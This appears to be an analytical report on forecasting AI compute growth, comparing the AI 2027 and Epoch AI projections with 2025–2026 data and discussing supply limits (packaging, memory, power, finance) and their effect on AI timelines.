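Epoch AI's coverage also changes over time. Its data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in late 2022 for Google and only in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The last three account for about a quarter of the compute it records as sold in early 2024, so their addition looks like growth. This has little effect on the long-run trend. From spring 2022 to autumn 2025, quarterly sales grew about 3.4-fold a year with them and 3.2-fold without them.

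### AI 2027's 18 million

Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, projected 18 million H100e for the end of that year. Whether this was too high or too low depends on whether we count chips sold or chips installed. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but buyers need time to install them. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, for example when Nvidia sells them to a server maker.

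| What counts as the stock | End of 2025 (million H100e) | Log error of the forecast of 18 | End of 2026, if recent growth continues | Log error of the forecast of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 20 | +0.05 | 53 | +0.12 |
| Chips running, one quarter after sale | 16 | −0.05 | 44 | +0.04 |
| Chips running, two quarters after sale | 12 | −0.18 | 34 | −0.07 |

Dean added up chip production, so the first row is the closest match. By that measure, the forecast was 10% too low. The first and last rows differ by much more than that. A 10% error is within the uncertainty of Epoch AI's count, so we can't be confident that the forecast was too low.

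Dean's forecast was fairly easy because more than half of the 18 million H100e already existed. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 9.6 million H100e by the end of March 2025, close to Dean's starting figure of 10 million. Dean had to predict only the next nine months of sales. The forecast implied sales of about 8 million H100e, but companies sold about 10.4 million, 30% more.

The forecast for the end of 2026 is a better test. If sales in each quarter are 2.5 times those of a year earlier, companies will add about 33 million H100e in 2026, compared with 22 million in Dean's forecast. That would bring the total sold to about 53 million, a third above the forecast of 40 million. The forecast will be too high only if sales in 2026 are less than about 1.5 times those of 2025.

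The data so far suggest faster growth than that. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Broadcom's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e in its third quarter, about 2.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for Google a year earlier. Sales could also speed up, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July, according to Epoch AI.

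### One developer's compute, and the authors' own grading

Dean also estimated how much compute the leading company could use, putting OpenAI at 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Growth of about 3.4-fold would have taken it to 1.55 million a year later. Epoch AI puts the actual figures at 386,000 and 1.74 million. Dean started too high and underestimated growth, but the 2025 forecast was close and falls well within Epoch AI's 90% interval.

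In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found compute growth mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. It stressed that it was extremely uncertain because companies reveal so little about training.

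The scenario described a public model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025. The largest 2025 run Epoch AI knew of, Grok 4's, used half that much compute. GPT-6 Astra came close to 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, so this part of the scenario was up to a year early.

The scenario's compute predictions fared much better than its other quantitative predictions. Overall, AI Futures Project found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the group averaged by category to keep compute from dominating the result. A plain average over all 15 gave 75%. People can be generous when grading their own forecasts, but the group used the method that gave the lower figure.

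### The growth rate depends on when the data begin

Epoch AI has fitted a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold. It describes this as growth in total computing capacity, but the regression uses the compute sold in each quarter. The rate of 2.5-fold a year since 2024 also measures growth in compute sold per quarter, and is lower because it excludes the 6-fold surge of 2023.

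Neither rate is wrong, but they lead to very different forecasts. Three more years of growth at 3.3-fold a year would multiply yearly additions by 36, while growth at 2.5-fold would multiply them by 16. The interval around the 3.3-fold rate does not include 2.5. It measures how well a single straight line (on a logarithmic scale) fits the data, and does not account for a possible change in the growth rate.

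At the end of 2023, a forecast of AI chip sales based on several years of growth would have been more accurate than one based on the latest year. Nvidia and Google had sold the equivalent of about 0.53 million H100 chips in the last quarter. Extending that year's 6-fold growth would have given about 12 million H100 equivalents for the third quarter of 2025, but the two companies actually sold 3.2 million. Epoch AI once found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Extending that rate would have given 2.3 million, about 30% too low.

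Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

Estimated growth in the largest training run is even more sensitive to the starting point, because a single model can determine the result. The next table shows the average yearly growth from several well-known runs to GPT-6 Astra's, which is dated to October 2026.

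| Starting run | Date | Compute (FLOP) | Average growth per year to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6×10²³ | 2.6× |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8×10¹⁹ | 8.4× |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1×10²³ | 3.5× |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2×10²⁵ | 2.9× |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 4×10²⁵ | 4.0× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | 1.6× |

GPT-1 was small for its time, so a trend that starts there mixes growth at the frontier with OpenAI's rise to the frontier. A regression over many models, like Epoch AI's, is less sensitive to such choices than a line between two points. But the compute estimates for the latest models matter most to a forecaster, and they are also the least certain. Epoch AI notes that it has limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025.

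### Power for 2030, reached about four years early

Epoch AI's 2024 study of training in 2030 projected about 30 GW of power for AI in the United States by that year, up from 3 GW at the end of 2023. It gave no figures for the years between, but growth at a constant annual rate would imply about 8 GW at the end of 2026.

The actual figure has to be estimated indirectly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in early 2026 that the chips sold so far would draw more than 10 GW, before counting servers, cooling and other equipment. Including that equipment roughly doubles the total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. If the same share applies to power, chips sold to US sites by late 2025 needed about 14 GW with that equipment included.

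Compute capacity has since grown about 2.6-fold in a year. If energy efficiency improved at its usual rate of 1.28-fold a year, the power required has roughly doubled, to about 29 GW. Some of the chips are not yet installed, and if installation takes two quarters, the chips now running would need closer to 20 GW. The United States has therefore reached, or will probably soon reach, the level the study expected in 2030. The log error against the steady path is between +0.4 and +0.6.

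The study relied on load forecasts that utilities later raised several times. Dean's forecast was closer but also too low. It projected that AI data centres worldwide would be using 15 GW at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's count of chips implies more than 20 GW.

The study's main conclusion, that the largest training run could keep growing 4-fold a year to 2030, has held up better than its power estimate. Training compute grew at almost exactly that rate from Llama 3.1 to GPT-6 Astra.

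### The stock has outgrown the largest run

From mid-2025 to autumn 2026, the world's stock of AI compute grew about 3.5-fold, from 12.6 million H100 equivalents to roughly 44 million, while the largest known training run grew 1.8-fold. At a third of their top 8-bit speed, all the AI chips ever sold could have repeated Grok 4's training in about 17 hours in mid-2025, and GPT-6 Astra's in about nine hours by autumn 2026.

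Developers could carry out much larger runs if they wanted to. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2026, the record holder on its list was a site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 700,000 H100e. Running at a third of its top speed for 100 days, the site could perform 4×10²⁷ operations, more than four times the compute of GPT-6 Astra.

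Developers use most of this capacity for experiments and for serving customers rather than for their largest training runs. A forecaster who predicted the stock correctly in mid-2025 but assumed that the largest run would grow at the same rate would have expected a run of about 1.7×10²⁷ FLOP by now, almost twice as large as the largest known run.

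## What limits compute supply now, and which past error does each limit resemble?

Chip makers could not meet demand for AI chips in late 2026. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that in October TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large and he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow. Forecasters have to judge how long such shortages will last and what could slow growth after them. Past forecasting errors help, but each limit on compute resembles a different error.

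| Limit | Closest past case | Which way a forecast would probably err |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | Clock speed | Too high over ten years, by little over three |
| Packaging and wafers | Solar panels | Too low if it follows suppliers' plans |
| Memory | Power stations of the 1970s | Too low if it treats the shortage as lasting |
| Power | Load forecasts | Too high from connection requests, too low from expected demand |
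| Construction times | Early warnings of a compute slowdown | Too low if it assumes a sharp slowdown soon |
| Length of training runs | Shorter steps in processors | Too high for the largest run |
| Finance | Fibre-optic cable around 2000 | Too low during the boom, much too high if it ends |
| Dependence on Taiwan | The Fukushima accident | Too high, but only if a rare event happens |

### Chip performance

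TSMC began volume production of its N2 process in late 2025 and plans to follow it with A14 in 2028. According to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), A14 will fit close to 20% more transistors into the same area and run 10% to 15% faster at the same power. Together, these gains raise performance per unit of area at most 1.38-fold in about three years, or 1.11-fold a year, compared with the 1.35-fold a year that Dean's forecast for AI 2027 assumed.

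Chip designers have to supply the rest. One of their main methods is to use shorter numbers, because halving the bits in each number lets a circuit do roughly twice as many operations a second. Nvidia's chips have already gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, so few halvings remain. Processor designers in the 1990s got a similar one-time gain in clock speed by dividing work into shorter steps. The roadmaps projected clock speeds far too high partly because they extended a trend that included this gain.

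But slower chip progress matters less for AI compute than it did for clock speed. Many ordinary programs must work step by step and gain little from a second processor. AI training can use hundreds of thousands of chips at once, so developers with enough money and electricity can make up for slower improvement by buying more. Engineers also got past many of the physical limits that the roadmaps' editors feared.

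A forecast that extends the past rate of improvement for ten years is therefore probably too high, though not by a factor of seven, as forecasts of clock speed were. The error should be small over two or three years. TSMC takes five to seven years to develop a process and bring it to high-volume production, so chip designers already know which processes they will use in 2028.

### Packaging and wafers

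Wei told analysts in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". The next table combines the earlier estimates of this capacity with newer ones for CoWoS, TSMC's main advanced packaging method. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) gives the figure for 2026 and the plan for 2028, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives the figure for 2027.

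| Year | Wafers a month | Growth over the year before | Wafers a month added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 37,500 | n/a | n/a |
| 2025 | about 70,000 | 1.9× | 32,500 |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 1.9× | 60,000 |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | 1.5× | 70,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3× | 60,000 |

The planned additions hardly change after 2026, the same pattern that the IEA projected for solar year after year. Multiplying the growth in packaging by Dean's 1.35 for chip efficiency gives 2.5-fold growth in new compute for 2026, 2.1-fold for 2027 and 1.8-fold for 2028. The 2026 figure matches the rate that Epoch AI has measured since 2024.

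This slowdown may not happen. TSMC's earlier plan of 1.6-fold growth a year would have taken it from 37,500 wafers a month to about 96,000 by the end of 2026, a quarter below the current estimate. Packaging lines are also a little like solar factories, in that a company can add more of the same equipment and learn from each line. Suppliers' plans for packaging are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

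The comparison with solar works less well for wafers, because many companies make interchangeable solar panels, while TSMC makes most AI chips and a new wafer factory takes years. TSMC is building quickly. *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company has nearly 25 construction projects, has brought the opening of its second Arizona factory forward to the third quarter of 2027, and will add another 3 nm factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, which adds 3 nm capacity sooner than new factories do, but the same equipment can only be converted once.

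TSMC also chooses to build less than its customers request. Wei said he believes every customer's figure, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Several customers may each plan to win the same AI business, just as one data centre can appear in several utilities' forecasts. TSMC therefore discounts the total and checks the progress of its customers' data centres, so its chips do not end up in storage. An analyst who adds up the chip designers' sales targets would miss this discount and overestimate supply.

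### Memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They have so much pricing power that Wei joked on TSMC's July call that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. Buyers outside AI are also paying more, and TSMC said on the same call that rising component prices were putting pressure on consumer and other price-sensitive markets.

AI companies can get more memory in the short run by outbidding phone makers, even if total production hardly grows. A gigabyte of HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so other buyers lose more memory than AI companies gain. AI companies can't keep expanding their supply this way indefinitely, because they can take over other buyers' share of the capacity only once.

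The best historical comparison for the memory shortage is with the American utilities of the 1970s, which started power stations when demand seemed certain to keep rising and opened many of them after growth had slowed. Memory factories also take years to build, and the industry has repeatedly gone from shortage to glut. A forecaster who treats the present shortage as permanent will probably project too little memory for the end of the decade.

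However, utilities could usually pass such costs on to customers, while memory makers bear their own losses. They lost heavily in a glut as recently as 2023, so their managers have a reason to expand slowly. The shortage could therefore last longer than you would expect from high prices alone.

Memory matters most for running models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million AI agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. The choice of model changes this result more than any likely error in the memory forecast.

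### Power, turbines and grid connections

On TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, managers said that their large cloud customers had planned their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck (Statementdog transcript). But in April the head of a cloud infrastructure company said that "the power that's available through 2026 is already all spoken for" (Tech Brew, *The great compute crunch*, 2026). Both could be right, since companies that reserved power early can plug in every chip they receive, while a newcomer may find no power available. In that case, power affects which developer gets compute more than it affects the size of the world's compute stock.

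Buyers of large gas turbines face a long wait. GE Vernova, one of three main manufacturers, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 GW, or four years of output at the 20 GW a year it planned to reach in 2026. Data centre developers can use smaller turbines, engines or batteries instead, but each unit of electricity usually costs more.

Connection requests have the duplication problem described earlier, so a projection that counts them as future supply will be too high. A projection that treats utilities' demand forecasts as a ceiling will probably be too low, as the one in Epoch AI's 2024 study was.

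Even a correct power forecast can lead to a wrong compute forecast. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These rates equal 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year, so computing per watt at the largest sites has grown about 1.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, a forecaster who used Epoch AI's longer-run figure of 1.28-fold a year would project about a third too little compute after four years.

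### Will longer construction times slow growth?

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer. Investors do not know how much AI will earn, so they are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would rather fund one stage, see what the resulting models earn, then decide on the next. As the stages get larger, developers face new constraints with longer lead times.

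| Step | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Substantially upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

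Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. It estimated that OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

The delay is so long because it accumulates. Growth of 2.2-fold is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so at a year of delay per tenfold increase, each stage takes roughly four months longer than the one before. Over five stages, the extra 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months add up to five years. The estimate depends heavily on the delay per tenfold increase. If it were four months, which Epoch AI considered plausible, the total delay would be less than two years.

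Epoch AI also listed reasons why the effect might be smaller. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although one to two years was more typical. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and investors might commit earlier if tests of AI models predicted revenue better. A government could also pay for a crash programme.

The evidence since then points to a smaller effect. Epoch AI's 2025 article projected Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now lists it at 3.7 million H100e in January 2028, which would make it the largest site in the world. If the record for the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 4.4 to 6.5 million H100e by then, depending on which 2026 record is used as the starting point. Hyperion is therefore two to six months behind the trend, which suggests a mild slowdown, and planned sites could still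 be delayed.

In 2022, CSET warned of real obstacles but expected them to matter too soon, and Epoch AI may have made the same mistake. But the longest lead times in Epoch AI's table are for chip factories, and AI companies only recently started to run out of factory capacity, so its argument could still prove right around the end of the decade.

### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

Epoch AI has a separate argument about the length of a single training run. Suppose a developer must finish a model by time T and has a fixed budget for chips. If training starts at time S, it lasts T − S. Starting later leaves less time but lets the developer buy better chips. When chips improve at a continuous rate g, the compute in the run is proportional to

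(T − S) × e^(gS)

This is largest when T − S = 1/g. If price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year, g is ln 1.35, or 0.30, and the best length is about 40 months. Software also improves while the developer waits. If its efficiency grows 3-fold a year, that adds ln 3, or 1.10, to g, which becomes 1.40. The best length is then 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped lengthening, more and faster chips would raise training compute about 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, based on Epoch's breakdown of past growth.

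The limit is sensitive to the rate of software progress. If software improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's newer best guess, the best length for a training run would fall to less than five months. Developers could ease this limit by adopting some software improvements during a run.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023; *Empirical Evidence* below), from a mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested the model on 95 past runs. The average run used chips that were about two and a half years old, so developers were evidently not timing their runs to get the best hardware. They also had less reason to do so than the model assumes, because they can reuse the same chips for the next training run.

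The longest run in the data lasted six months, which ruled out only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months. *Empirical Evidence* therefore rejects the model as a description of how developers decide but describes its other upper bounds as plausible. Epoch AI replied in the comments, defending the argument as an upper bound and adding that it was not the only consideration in choosing a run's length.

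Longer training runs resemble the shorter steps that raised clock speeds in the 1990s, because both raise a growth rate only temporarily. A forecast that extends the whole past trend in the largest training run is therefore probably too high. But chip designers had no spare clock speed to fall back on, whereas AI developers use only part of their chips for their largest run and could use more if they thought a larger model was worth it. That choice does not affect the world's total stock of compute.

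### Finance and the fibre boom

The five largest cloud companies have paid for much of the AI expansion from their own earnings, but Epoch AI calculates that their capital spending grew about 70% a year from spring 2023 to early 2026, while their operating cash flow grew about 23%. If those trends continued, their combined spending would overtake their combined cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

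The companies are turning to outside money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. PIMCO, a large bond investor, counts $822 billion in future lease payments that the cloud companies have promised but not yet recorded on their balance sheets.

So far, forecasts of this spending have been too low. The Next Web (2026) reported that analysts' average forecast of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* projects that spending will jump to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. The solar forecasts wrongly predicted a similar plateau, but a plateau is more plausible for AI spending because it depends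 on lenders.

The fibre boom of the late 1990s shows how badly a forecast can fail when lenders and builders believe the same growth rate. The telecommunications company WorldCom spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in 1998. That year Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs examined the available data and found that traffic was only about doubling each year. It had doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, but that surge was over. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold at the rate WorldCom claimed, compared with 16-fold if it doubled each year.

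Companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the faster growth they expected, while engineers learned to send many colours of light through one fibre, which multiplied the capacity of every cable. By 2002 only a few percent of long-distance fibre in the United States was in use. WorldCom went bankrupt that year, and American telecommunications companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003. Internet traffic kept growing fast throughout. A forecaster could have predicted demand for data correctly and still greatly overestimated orders for new cable.

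AI companies are in some ways in a stronger position than the companies that laid fibre. Customers use AI chips as soon as the chips are running, while most of the fibre went unused. The five cloud companies are also profitable. But a chip loses much of its value within about four years, while fibre lasts for decades, so AI companies have less time to earn back what they spend.

Both booms also relied on suppliers' credit. Around 2000 the equipment maker Lucent promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, and took losses when some of them failed. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a 2026 case study by Epoch AI, describes a larger arrangement for Anthropic. Investors committed $34.5 billion in debt to buy Google TPUs, which Anthropic will rent for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt. Investors accepted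 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because lenders provided this money when Anthropic's revenue was still small. The Information instead calls capital the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that one gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. The Anthropic deal is good evidence that money was available in 2026, but weaker evidence of lenders' confidence in AI developers, because an established supplier backed 87% of the debt.

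If spending did level off, compute would grow much more slowly. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems has grown 3.55-fold a year, mostly because developers spent more. On that trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. With a fixed budget, computing power would grow only as fast as price-performance improves, which is 1.4-fold a year.

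One commenter replied that chip makers would have to accept lower profits if spending stalled, making data centres 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov answered that this would be a one-time gain, equal to less than three years of growth at the slower rate. Another commenter expected 1.56-fold growth a year, because factories would keep expanding. If spending stayed flat from 2027 to 2030, the world's new capacity would grow about 2.7-fold in that time, compared with 16-fold at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year.

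### Export controls and Taiwan

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly. For example, it blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed sales again that summer. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site.

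A forecast that assumes today's export rules will last repeats the IEA's assumption of fixed policies. But new solar subsidies increased the total amount of solar power installed worldwide, while export rules mostly change who gets the chips. As long as demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell elsewhere what it cannot sell in China. A change in the rules would therefore cause a larger error in a forecast of China's share of compute than in a forecast of the world's total.

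Dependence on Taiwan could cause a much larger error. According to Zhang, TSMC plans to build 13 more advanced factories there over the next several years and five or six abroad. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could stop most production of new AI chips. The Fukushima accident similarly made earlier forecasts of nuclear power too high, but it affected a much smaller part of its industry.

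If such an event had a 2% chance of happening each year (a made-up figure for illustration), the chance over four years would be about 8%. That would hardly change a forecaster's central estimate, but it should substantially lower the bottom of a 90% interval. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the compute stock would stop growing long before it shrank.

### Why the limits move together

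A forecaster might estimate the chance that each limit will stop the trend, then combine those chances as if the limits were independent. Suppose chips, memory, power and finance each have a 10% chance of falling short. If the shortages are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If all four always occur together, the chance is only 10%, but relieving one shortage would not help because the other three would remain.

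These limits all depend on expected revenue. If investors began to expect less revenue from AI, developers would order fewer chips, lenders would charge more, and cloud companies would cancel data centres and the power contracts that go with them. A few companies make most of these decisions, since five own 71% of the compute stock. Wei said the opening schedule for the factories in TSMC's latest $100 billion expansion in Arizona would depend on the market. Supplier plans are poor independent evidence that demand will continue, because suppliers would change them if demand fell.

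High prices also push customers toward other suppliers, which should ease the shortage. *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) reports that TSMC may raise its packaging prices by up to 20%, and that Intel's packaging method is a possible alternative. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that the shortage has already sent orders to other chip factories, packaging companies and testing firms. Wei welcomed the competition in packaging, because customers who can package more chips elsewhere will buy more of TSMC's wafers.

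However, new supply arrives late. According to HardverFokusz.hu, packaging equipment takes six to eight months to arrive, and a new plant takes three years to reach full output. Plants started in late 2026 would therefore reach full output around the end of 2029, whether or not customers still want the chips. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but told analysts he was not sure whether it would dip before then.

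## How much does an error in compute move an AI timeline?

Suppose a milestone requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If training compute grows 4-fold a year and software efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and the milestone is 2.8 years away (ln 1,000 / ln 12).

If compute grows 2-fold a year instead of 4-fold (half the rate on a logarithmic scale) and software still improves 3-fold, the wait is 3.9 years. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so slower compute growth could also slow software progress. If software progress slows in the same proportion, to 1.7-fold a year, effective compute grows only 3.5-fold a year and the wait is 5.6 years, twice as long as with the original growth rates.

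The next table shows how far different errors would move the same date.

| Error | Delay if software is unaffected | Delay if software slows with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute is half the projected level throughout | 3 months | 6 months |
| Training compute is 6.4 times below the projected level | 9 months | 16 months |
| Compute growth halves after two years | 4 months | 9 months |
| Compute growth halves now | 13 months | 33 months |
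| The milestone needs 10 times more effective compute | 11 months | 11 months |
| The milestone needs 1,000 times more effective compute | 33 months | 33 months |

The factor of 6.4 comes from the earlier worked example, where it was the 90% limit for new AI chips four years ahead. The row assumes that the whole error carries over to training compute.

An error in the level of compute moves an AI timeline only slightly, because growth soon makes up the difference. The AI 2027 forecast of the world's compute stock at the end of 2026 looks about a quarter too low, which would shift the timeline by six to eleven weeks. An error in the growth rate, however, makes the projected compute stock less accurate every year.

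The assumed 3-fold software gain is a common estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, all between about 3-fold and 4-fold a year. But Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change such estimates by almost a factor of ten. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold a year, the milestone is 1.9 years away, and halving compute growth adds only five months if software is unaffected but still doubles the wait if software slows too.

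### Why time horizons might follow compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give an argument for the last column of the table. They forecast the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is software efficiency and E is the compute a developer spends on experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, software progress depends on experiments, and β represents how much harder new ideas become to find.

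Dividing the second equation by A shows that software efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. The growth rate of software efficiency therefore settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that it moves halfway to that rate within months.

They also assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of a developer's research and development (R&D) compute. This gives:

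growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same software. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months and compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. If both rates were constant, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

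The study puts γ at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, a tenfold increase in training compute would make the time horizon 2.8 times as long if software stayed the same. If experimental compute also grew tenfold, software would improve too, and the horizon would eventually be almost eight times as long. About half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from better software.

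To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share algorithms but differ in compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model split its compute between model size and training data. The data covered about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but the slope flattened a little at the high end of that range.

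The authors do not consider this decisive, because it covers only two families. It also tests only γ and cannot show that experimental compute drives software progress, the assumption behind the largest delays.

### Seven years later, on OpenAI's own spending plans

The study estimates future compute from OpenAI's projection of its own spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It converts dollars to FLOP by assuming that price-performance keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The study assumes that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues after 2030.

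AI then reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches the same horizon seven years later than under the simple trend. This delay is longer because the 80% milestone is further away, so more of the remaining progress comes after growth slows.

The delays get longer if γ falls as models grow, which the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest. In a version of the model that allows for this, the delay in reaching the one-week horizon at 50% reliability is seven years instead of two.

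These dates depend on one company's spending plan, and the authors call the scenario "primarily illustrative". Projections of AI spending have since risen. If compute growth slowed later than in the scenario, more of the near-term milestones would come before the slowdown.

The assumption of constant growth has also held up poorly. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons have doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, which is roughly 10-fold growth a year, while training compute kept growing at about its old rate. The simple trend in the study reached a one-month horizon, at 50% reliability, in 2029, about four years after its data ended. At twice the speed, that milestone would arrive in about 2027, before the projected slowdown starts.

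Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The fourth measure, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. In the same period, developers were also using more reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers, and more compute to run each model. Whitfill and colleagues' input does not include this increase in the compute used to run models.

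### Could software keep improving without more compute?

The study's second equation has no term for researchers, so the model excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better systems do more research, and progress speeds up on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their model applies only until such an acceleration begins.

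An appendix adds human researchers to the equation. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But this version leaves out AI researchers, whose number could grow much faster than a company can hire people.

By the appendix's numbers, if compute growth fell from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, total research labour, human and AI, would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep time horizons on the old path. Human hiring could not come close to that rate. AI labour growing that fast is less implausible, since Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. However, the equation lets labour replace compute without limit, and agents would be much less useful without compute for their experiments. Agents also run on the same chips as the experiments, so slower compute growth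 would limit AI labour too.

The AI Futures Project's model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, tests whether research could keep speeding up through better "research taste" alone once AI does all of it. Research taste is the skill of choosing and learning from experiments. In the median case, better taste is not enough, because each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of the simulations each doubling takes less time, so progress accelerates without extra chips. These results depend heavily on guesses about how fast AI acquires taste.

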